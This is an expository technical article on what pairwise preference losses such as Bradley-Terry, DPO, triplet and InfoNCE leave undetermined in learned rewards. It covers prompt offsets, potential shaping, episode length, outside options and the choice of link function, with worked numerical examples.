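# What pairwise preference objectives leave underdetermined in learned values

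## What do pairwise preference objectives train on?

A pairwise preference objective is a formula for training an AI system on comparisons. A person or another AI system judges which of two items is better, or which is closer to a third item. The formula, which engineers call a loss, turns each judgement into a number that is low when the system's scores agree with the judgement and high when they disagree. Training adjusts the system's parameters to reduce the average loss. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT partly in this way in 2022, and comparisons are now one of the main ways to train language models on judgements about good and bad answers. The losses in common use depend only on differences between scores, so quite different sets of scores can fit the same judgements equally well.

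Developers use comparisons when a task has no right answer to check against. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). No test settles which poem is better, but a reader can still choose. Zhao (2026) adds in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a rater may be unsure whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but confident about which of two answers is safer.

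The preference data used in training is often less detailed than what the labellers gave. Labellers for early versions of Anthropic's Claude marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, almost everyone now reduces such ratings to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer before training. The labeller can also be a model instead of a person, and the textbook notes that a strong model picks the preferred answer in most of the popular datasets for one family of these methods. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

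In 2026, preference training is one of several parts of post-training. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, lists it alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a move from the single pipeline of 2022 to recipes that combine many specialist models. Developers still use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate scoring model, for models such as Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert considers DPO a way to make a solid model but not the best one.

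### One comparison, three losses

In a comparison that Zhao describes, the prompt is a medical question, and the rater prefers a cautious answer that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected answer (the loser).

The first loss grew out of the ranking of players in tournaments. Zermelo introduced the underlying model in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Every player has a positive strength, and the chance that one player beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. For answers, the strength is $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r(x,y)$ is a score that can be any number. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the strengths of the winner and the loser, the chance that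 the cautious answer wins is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + s_l} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The sign $\succ$ reads "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $z=0$. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability,

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

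averaged over all the comparisons in the data. If the cautious answer scores one point above the short one, the model gives it a 73% chance of winning and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the short answer leads by a point, the loss is 1.31. Zhao calls the whole procedure "logistic regression on reward differences".

The score $r$ comes from a reward model, which developers usually make out of a language model. They take a pretrained model, one that has already learned to predict text, and remove its last layer, whose job is to output probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The rest of the network reads the prompt and the answer as one sequence and computes a vector of activations at every token. The vector at the last token, $h(x,y)$, is the representation of the whole exchange, and one new linear layer turns it into a score:

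$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h(x,y) + b.$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each entry of $h$, the product $w^{\top}h$ is the weighted sum of those entries, and $b$ is a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents this as the typical design, and Lambert describes it as the default. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe does not use the outputs at any earlier tokens, either in training or afterwards.

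For example, *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, added a randomly initialised linear layer to each of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trained the layer and the language model beneath it together on the Bradley-Terry loss. Each comparison therefore changes the representation as well as the weights that compute a score from it. The loss provides no training signal for the number $b$, because $b$ adds the same amount to both scores and cancels in the subtraction. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) leaves $b$ out of the formula, which has no effect on any predicted comparison.

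DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. It works on the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers: $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, serves as the baseline. In the form that Lambert gives, the loss on one comparison is

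$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The positive constant $\beta$ comes from a penalty on moving away from the reference model. Each logarithm measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began, and $\beta$ times that logarithm stands where the reward stood. (The substitution also produces a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this term cancels.)

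Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-probability of the cautious answer by 1 and lowered that of the short answer by 2. The difference is 3, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55. A policy that has lowered the two log-probabilities by 4 and 7 has the same loss, although it gives the preferred answer less often than the reference model did. Lambert warns that a larger margin between the two answers lowers the loss even while the preferred one becomes rarer.

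The third kind of loss trains an embedding, a function $f$ that places items as points in a space where nearness stands for similarity. Engineers call such losses contrastive. (The RLHF Book uses the word more widely, for any loss that compares two or more examples, which takes in the two losses above.) Search systems can learn from a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one, and the medical comparison fits the same mould if the prompt plays the part of the query. The triplet loss is

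$$L_{\mathrm{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(f(x), f(y_w)) - d(f(x), f(y_l)) + m\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance and $m$ is a margin, the head start that the preferred item must have before the loss falls to zero. With a margin of 0.2, distances of 0.6 and 0.7 give a loss of 0.1, and so do distances of 5.6 and 5.7.

A popular relative, InfoNCE, sets one matching item against several others $y_1, \dots, y_k$ and uses a similarity, $\mathrm{sim}$, instead of a distance:

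$$L_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,y_w)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,y_w)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,y_j)/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how sensitive the loss is to differences between similarities. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its numerator shows that the loss depends only on these differences. With a single non-matching item, the formula is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\mathrm{sim}/\tau$ as the score.

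The similarity to InfoNCE extends beyond the algebra. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) consider the case where preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources. An answer's Bradley-Terry score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the preferred source and its probability under the rejected source. The same log ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, a method closely related to InfoNCE.

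Zhao writes the losses of direct preference methods as a decreasing function of $\Delta$, the winner's score minus the loser's. This template covers all the losses above.

| Loss | Score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ | Loss for a difference $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | $r(x,y)$ | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ |
| DPO | $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ |
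| Triplet | $-d(f(x),f(y))$ | $\max(0,\, m-\Delta)$ |
| InfoNCE, one non-matching item | $\mathrm{sim}(x,y)/\tau$ | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ |

### Identifiability and invariance

Suppose a reward model assigns scores of 2, 1 and 0 to answers A, B and C to the same prompt. It predicts that A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. A second reward model that scores the same answers 102, 101 and 100 makes identical predictions. The two models therefore have the same loss on any set of comparisons among the three answers, so no amount of such data could distinguish them.

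Adding 100 to every score is an invariance, meaning a change to a reward, a policy or a representation that leaves all the data it predicts unchanged. Invariances limit what is identifiable. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would fix it uniquely, which requires any two different values of it to predict different data. It is partially identifiable if the data fix it up to a known set of changes. Bradley-Terry scores are partially identifiable or, as Fang and colleagues put it, identifiable "only up to an additive constant". Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 is not an invariance, because it raises the predicted probability that A beats B from 73% to 88%, and enough verdicts would reveal the difference.

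Underdetermination is the broader term. It applies whenever the evidence fits more than one answer, whether the cause is an invariance, a shortage of data, or something else.

Statisticians usually fix the free constant by convention. They require the scores to sum to zero, which turns both sets above into 1, 0 and −1, or they set one item's score to zero. This makes the numbers unique without adding any information about the answers. The comparisons would look the same whether all three answers were excellent or all three were dangerous advice. A reward model has one such constant for every prompt (a prompt offset), because the usual comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore does not, by itself, mean that the first answer is better. The offset does not affect the choice of the best answer to a single prompt.

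### Three sources of ambiguity

More comparisons of the same kind cannot remove an invariance, because it comes from the loss itself. Other questions stay open only because nobody collected the comparison that would settle them. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the scores of A and B can move up or down together relative to those of C and D without affecting the fit. Comparing A with C would connect the two pairs. Fang and colleagues treat a connected set of comparisons as necessary for a global ranking.

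Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs of answers, of the mismatch between the true and predicted probabilities that one answer beats the other. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. If a pair never appears, its weight is zero, and the model's prediction for it doesn't affect the loss.

For language models, nearly every pair of answers has weight zero. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the use of the Bradley-Terry model to rank chatbots with its use in reward modelling. Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from rival chatbots, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among about 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$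 answers yield $N/2$ comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. A reward model can score them only because similar answers have similar representations, and what it learns from one pair carries over to others.

A comparison only partly determines what carries over to new cases. In the medical example, the verdict does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how they would judge two longer answers. Zhao concludes that the inference "is underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". Further comparisons could narrow this gap if someone thinks to collect suitable ones.

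More data does not help when the assumed model of the labeller is wrong. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from one set of assumptions: every answer has a fixed true value, each labeller adds a personal bias and picks the answer with the higher total, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. Lambert doubts that human preferences are this regular, because they change during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

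Cyclic preferences are the clearest failure, because no set of scores can reproduce them. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50% for each pair instead of 60%. If the pair A and B occurs twice as often as each of the others, the best fit puts A about 0.08 above C, and C about 0.08 above B. The labellers' preferences are unchanged, and most still prefer C to A, so the ranking comes from how often each pair was sampled. Pukdee and colleagues describe the general case, in which no scores fit the preferences and training settles on the closest Bradley-Terry model, which depends on the frequency of each pair.

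With sparse data, a wrong model of the labeller can also go undetected. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, need at least three comparisons to show up, so they cannot appear in a dataset where each answer is compared only once. Some set of scores will rank every pair in such a dataset correctly, whether or not the labellers' preferences have the form the model assumes.

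## Which changes to a reward leave every comparison the same?

A developer with an unlimited budget could collect thousands of verdicts on every pair of answers. Training would then approach the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, which Pukdee and colleagues split into a constant and an average mismatch. Let $p$ be the true share of verdicts that favour one answer over another, and $q$ the share that the reward model predicts. If the two answers in a comparison always differ, the expected loss is

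$$L = C + \mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, q)\big], \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the compared pairs, and the constant $C$ is the unpredictability of the verdicts. The divergence $D$ is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B and a model predicts 50%. Its loss is 0.69, of which 0.58 comes from $C$ and 0.11 from $D$. Training can remove the 0.11 but not the 0.58, because the labellers disagree.

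If some set of scores fits the true probabilities, minimising the loss recovers the right probability for every pair in the data, but more than one set of scores gives those probabilities.

Minimizing the loss on different preferences can also produce the same scores. Pukdee and colleagues generated one set of artificial preferences from a Bradley-Terry model, then made a second set by altering the first so that no scores could fit it exactly but the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training on either set produced nearly the same scores, so one could not tell from the scores alone which set had been used. The predicted probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on the first set and about 7 on the second.

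### A score relative to the rejected answers

When the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources, the learned score is the log ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two, so it depends on the rejected answers as much as on the preferred ones. The following example changes only the rejected source.

| Answer | Preferred source | First rejected source | Score | Second rejected source | Score |
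|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.6 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.92 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

A ranks highest with the first source of rejected answers and C ranks highest with the second, although A is the most common preferred answer in both.

Some real datasets come close to this arrangement. In the Olmo 3 data, a large model wrote the chosen answers and a much smaller one wrote the rejected ones. If the two models answer independently, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs would score an answer by how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write it. That score probably follows quality in many cases, but it would also reward any harmless habit of the large model, such as a favourite phrase.

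The log ratio does not apply when someone writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are then not independent. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may fit such data badly.

### The prompt offset

Adding the same offset $C(x)$ to the score of every answer to a prompt $x$ changes no comparison when the loss subtracts one answer's score from another's, because the offset cancels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of groups of reward models, describes all rewards of the form $r(x,y)+C(x)$ as equivalent under the loss.

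If the comparisons link all the answers to a prompt $x$, the only change that leaves every prediction the same is adding one offset to the rewards of all those answers. The logistic function always increases, so if two rewards $r$ and $r'$ give the same predictions, they must give the same difference between any two compared answers. Adding these differences along the links shows that $r$ and $r'$ also agree on the difference between each answer $y$ and one fixed answer $y_0$. Then $r'(x,y) - r(x,y)$ equals the offset $r'(x,y_0) - r(x,y_0)$, which is the same for every $y$.

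*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds of the comparisons, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, sum to zero around every cycle. The scores are then unique up to an additive constant. The log-odds are 1 for a 73% preference and 2 for an 88% preference. If A beats B and B beats C with 73% each, and A beats C with 88%, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, so exact scores exist. If three answers beat each other in a circle with 60% each, the sum is about 1.2, so no exact scores exist.

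The offset has no effect on the usual training of a language model. Developers typically look for the policy that maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

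Adding $C(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, and the factor cancels. For example, suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability and $\beta = 1$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of 102, 101 and 100.

The result also holds for a network too small to represent the best policy exactly, because the offset raises the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, the average of $C(x)$ over the prompts. This assumes that the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives, which is false in tasks with several steps.

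### Where the offset matters

Some uses of a reward model compare scores between prompts. A developer may keep only the answers that score above 4 as examples for further training, or look for the prompts on which a model does worst. If each prompt's scores include an arbitrary offset, such a filter may select answers because their prompts have high offsets, not because the answers are good. Zhao advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. Better tests are the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons, the calibration of its probabilities, and the behaviour of the policies trained on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a similar caution for economists, who might want to treat a learned reward as a measure of people's welfare.

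Trouble also arises when developers combine several reward models. One cautious method scores each answer by the lowest score that any of the models gives it, so that a single model's mistake cannot make a bad answer look good. In this example, two models score two answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | Minimum after adding 10 to model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
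| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At first A has the higher minimum. Adding 10 to both of model 1's scores changes none of its predicted comparisons, but B now has the higher minimum because model 2's score is the lower one for both answers. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore call the minimum and the median meaningless when each model has its own offsets. The mean avoids this problem because an offset in one model shifts every answer's mean score by the same amount.

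Their remedy is a centring penalty, which adds a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2,$$

with a small positive $\eta$. The penalty pushes the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. Scores of 102 and 101 would become 0.5 and −0.5, with the same difference. If labellers compare three answers in all three pairs, the sums can all be zero only if every score is zero, so the penalty then also shrinks the differences a little.

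After centring, all the models follow the same convention, so the minimum of their rewards has a definite meaning, but the penalty adds no information about the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a text is toxic or factually correct, do not have free offsets.

### Is any of the answers acceptable?

A reward model trained on comparisons has no threshold between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Many systems generate several answers to a prompt and show the user the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If all the answers are bad, the method picks the least bad one, and its score doesn't distinguish it from a good answer.

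Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose to collect the missing information by letting labellers reject all the answers. Economists call this an outside option. The new score is the log-odds of choosing an answer over rejecting everything:

$$R(x,y) = \log P(\text{choose } y) - \log P(\text{reject all}).$$

A positive score means that labellers would choose the answer more often than they would reject every answer. If 50% of labellers choose the first of two answers, 20% choose the second and 30% reject both, the scores are 0.51 and −0.41. The differences between scores are the same as in a Bradley-Terry model, but the zero point now has a meaning. The standard it represents still varies between prompts, because labellers may demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one.

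The zero point comes from how often labellers reject everything, so developers can destroy it by rebalancing the data. If someone thinks the example contains too many rejections and removes half of them, both scores rise by 0.69. The second answer's score becomes 0.29, which makes the answer appear acceptable. Rho and Lee advise against such resampling for this reason.

They tested the method on a small scale, using a 270-million-parameter model to complete film reviews and a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. Completions classified as positive counted as acceptable. Across 1,000 test prompts, the number of unacceptable completions that the reward model rated as acceptable rose from 104 with one sample per prompt to 210 with the best of 32. The reward model already had a zero point, but its estimates contained errors, and choosing the highest of 32 scores tends to select an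 overestimate. A stricter threshold and sampling in two batches of 16 reduced the number to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. An outside option therefore supplies a threshold, but developers may have to raise it when they sample many answers.

Some data already contains rejections. Labellers for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark that neither answer was valid, but according to Rho and Lee, its developers used that label only to remove those examples.

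In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) also label individual answers by whether each exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. They prove that two thresholds are enough to fix both an answer's average score and the spread of opinions about it. If the noise is known, as in the Bradley-Terry model, one threshold is enough to fix the level of the scores. The labels in their experiments came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. A reward model that had itself learned from comparisons would pass its own arbitrary offsets on to the new one.

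### Linking the comparisons

The number of free constants depends on which answers labellers compare. If chains of comparisons connect all the answers, there is one free constant, and a single convention to fix it makes the scores unique, as Fang and colleagues explain. If the answers fall into several groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own free constant.

The best-fitting scores may be infinite even when they are unique. If one answer wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Ford proved in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in the first group beats some item in the second.

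Preference datasets usually fail both conditions, because each answer typically appears in only one comparison. Adding a constant to both scores in any one pair then leaves every comparison the same, and every winner is unbeaten, so fitting a separate score to each answer would give scores that are neither unique nor finite. A reward model links the pairs through similarities its network has learned, and no labeller has checked those links.

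Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset links the answers that matter in use. For any two scoring functions that the network could represent, they divide the functions' disagreement on the compared pairs by their disagreement on the answers in a test set. The connectivity of the data is the lowest value of this ratio over all such pairs of functions. A value near zero means that two functions could fit the comparisons almost equally well and still rank the test answers differently. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not count as disagreement, because the measure only considers differences within a prompt.

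They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of these, UltraFeedback. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two safety datasets with low connectivity to the test data, reached accuracies of 74% and 75%. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78%, although it separated the answers by smaller margins. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82%. The test covered only four datasets, and connectivity explains only part of the differences, since PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity.

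Comparing answers to two different prompts would link the offsets of those prompts. With enough such comparisons, only one constant would remain undetermined for the whole reward model. Sun and colleagues find nothing in the theory that restricts comparisons to a single prompt. They recommend mixing prompts to reduce labelling errors, rather than to link the offsets. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and labellers make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In one of their examples, labellers judge 67.5% of pairs from the same prompt correctly. Their formula gives 72.5% for pairs from different prompts if average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within them.

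They assume that one scale of quality covers all prompts, and that a labeller's accuracy depends only on how far apart two answers are on that scale. It is less clear how a labeller should judge whether a poem about a goldfish is better than an answer about a drug's side effects. The verdict might reflect how important or difficult the prompts are. Even a fully connected dataset leaves the last constant free, so it does not show whether any answer is acceptable.

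### Tasks with several steps

In a single exchange, the policy has no influence on its prompt, but an agent that acts over many steps influences what it faces next, which allows many more changes to the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes these changes for several kinds of data.

In their setting, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, moves to a next state $s'$ with some probability, and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that transition. A trajectory is a complete sequence of transitions from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite piece of one. The return $G$ of either is the sum of its rewards, with the reward after $t$ steps multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Labellers compare returns, and the probability of each verdict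 follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a known level of noise.

Comparisons of fragments give the most information about the reward, and with unlimited data they determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the environment. This result depends on allowing fragments of any length, including an empty one with a return of zero. When a labeller compares a single transition with the empty fragment, the probability of each verdict determines that transition's reward. The empty fragment serves the same purpose as the option to reject all answers.

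Comparisons of whole trajectories leave more open. One can choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, called a potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is known as potential shaping. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and one intermediate state has a potential of 10, while all others have zero. Entering that state now earns 9 extra points, and leaving it loses 10. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. In general, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. If that potential is the same for all starting states, every return changes by the same amount and all comparisons stay the same. Comparisons of whole trajectories therefore cannot determine which step deserved the credit. They also contain no information about transitions the agent can never reach from a starting state.

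Skalse and colleagues also consider labellers who always pick the option with the higher return. Their choices reveal less than noisy ones because they show only the order of the returns. If these labellers also compare lotteries, such as a certain outcome against an even chance of a better or a worse one, their choices determine the returns except for the zero point and unit, as in classical expected utility theory.

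| Data, in unlimited amounts | What stays free |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free order of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions and the unit of reward; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |
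| Error-free order of whole trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus the unit of reward, and possibly more |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus the unit of reward |

This freedom does not matter for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. For most of these kinds of data, that is true of finding the best behaviour in the same environment, because potential shaping and a change of unit do not affect which behaviour is best. Error-free orderings are the exception when outcomes depend on chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some positive amount. Winning ranks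 above the safe action and losing ranks below it whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

Other uses of a reward require knowing it more precisely. Some training methods add a bonus for varied behaviour, so the result depends on the size of the rewards relative to the bonus. Choices between lotteries don't determine the scale of the rewards, so they are not enough for these methods. Comparisons of whole trajectories are not enough to compute how much reward an agent can expect after each action, because potential shaping can change these values without changing the comparisons.

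A reward can also fail when developers use it in a new environment. A Q-function gives the expected return after each action in each state, but it determines only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. If two outcomes are equally likely, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the averages are 3.6 and 2. Skalse and colleagues consider data that can be derived from a Q-function, as an agent's own behaviour often can. They prove that for any choice of average rewards for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward fits the original data perfectly and has those averages in the new environment. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

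The theorem does not cover comparisons of trajectories or fragments, which can distinguish one outcome from another. But these comparisons contain no information about transitions that were impossible in the old environment and are possible in the new one. The reward for those transitions depends on the training method's inductive bias.

### Episodes of different lengths

In practice, labellers usually compare fragments of equal length, and Knox and colleagues show that this restriction can reverse the goal of a task. In their example, an agent moves through a grid and loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Suppose it can reach the goal in 5 steps or walk in circles for 100 steps until time runs out. The undiscounted returns are −5 and −100, so the best behaviour is to go straight to the goal.

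If we add 2 points to the reward of every step, each step earns 1 point. The direct route then earns 5 points in total and walking in circles earns 100, so the best behaviour is now to avoid the goal. But if labellers compare two fragments of 3 steps each, both returns rise by 6 and the difference between them does not change. The same is true for any two fragments of equal length, so no number of such comparisons could show which reward is correct.

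Comparing a single step with an empty fragment would show whether the step loses or gains a point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labellers would prefer the step 27% of the time if it loses 1 point and 73% of the time if it gains 1 point. The example therefore does not contradict the result of Skalse and colleagues, which covers fragments of any length.

Developers can also avoid the problem by making every episode equally long. If the agent stays at the goal for the remaining 95 steps and these steps normally earn nothing, adding 2 points to all 100 steps gives the direct route $5 + 190 = 195$ points and walking in circles 100, so going to the goal is again the better choice. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often use fixed-length episodes. In their own grid tasks with episodes of varying length, learning from summed rewards failed badly unless they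 corrected for the constant.

Knox and colleagues also propose a different model of the labeller, who prefers the fragment with less regret, meaning the one whose actions fall less far short of the best possible ones, rather than the one with the higher summed reward. Adding 2 points per step changes which actions are best, so it also changes the labeller's preferences. They prove that unlimited data from regret-based preferences determines the best behaviour, even when episodes vary in length. The model also predicted their human labellers' preferences better than summed rewards did. The proof assumes that labellers judge by regret, which is harder for people who cannot recognise the best action.

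Knox and colleagues note that for most language models a fragment is a single step, because the whole answer counts as one action. Episode length then has no effect, but it would matter for an assistant that receives a score from a reward model after every turn of a conversation and tries to maximise the total. Adding 2 points to every score would encourage longer conversations and subtracting 2 would encourage shorter ones, although the reward model would fit every comparison between answers to the same turn equally well in both cases.

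## Do comparisons reveal how much better one answer is?

A labeller who prefers answer A to answer B gives ordinal information, which is only the order of the two. Cardinal information also includes the size of the difference. No single comparison contains that size, although reward model scores of 3 and 1 seem to differ by a definite amount. That amount comes from an assumption about noise, that labellers agree more often when the difference between two answers is larger.

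Knowing the order of the answers is enough to pick the best one for a single prompt. The size of the differences matters when a change to a model improves some answers and makes others worse, because someone then has to decide whether the gains outweigh the losses.

### From frequencies to gaps

Suppose 100 labellers compare the same two answers and 60 of them choose A. To turn this frequency into a gap between two scores, we need a link function, which gives the probability of choosing the higher-scoring answer for each possible gap. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function, so the gap is the log-odds, $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that this equals the true difference in reward if labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

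Other links are just as natural as the logistic one. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, consider both the logistic link and the normal link, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Sun and colleagues derived the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that differences between labellers' biases follow a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's link, so choosing a link means choosing a distribution for the noise.

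| Share choosing the better answer | Logistic gap | Relative to 60% | Normal gap | Relative to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.7 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.4 | 1.28 | 5.1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11.3 | 2.33 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 17.0 | 3.09 | 12.2 |

The two links nearly agree up to 90% and then diverge, which can change a decision. For example, an update to a model might improve one answer according to 99% of labellers, but make ten other answers slightly worse according to 60% of labellers in each case. The update is worthwhile under the logistic link, where it gains 4.60 and loses 4.05, but not under the normal link, where it gains 2.33 and loses 2.53.

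Data can in principle show which link is right, because the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the logistic link predicts that 98.8% prefer A to C, and the normal link predicts 99.5%. Telling these two predictions apart takes thousands of verdicts on one pair. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes to learn the link from the comparisons along with the scores, requiring only that the link never decreases.

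Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how much such data could settle. Suppose two sets of scores predict the same choices through two different links. Some function $m$ then converts every gap in one set into the corresponding gap in the other. Because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, the function must satisfy $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$, and the only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant. The ratios between gaps are therefore identifiable without knowing the link, and only the prompt offsets and one overall scale stay free. The scale has no effect on the best policy if developers set a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. (It does have an effect with a fixed penalty $\beta$, because doubling all rewards then halves the weight of the penalty.)

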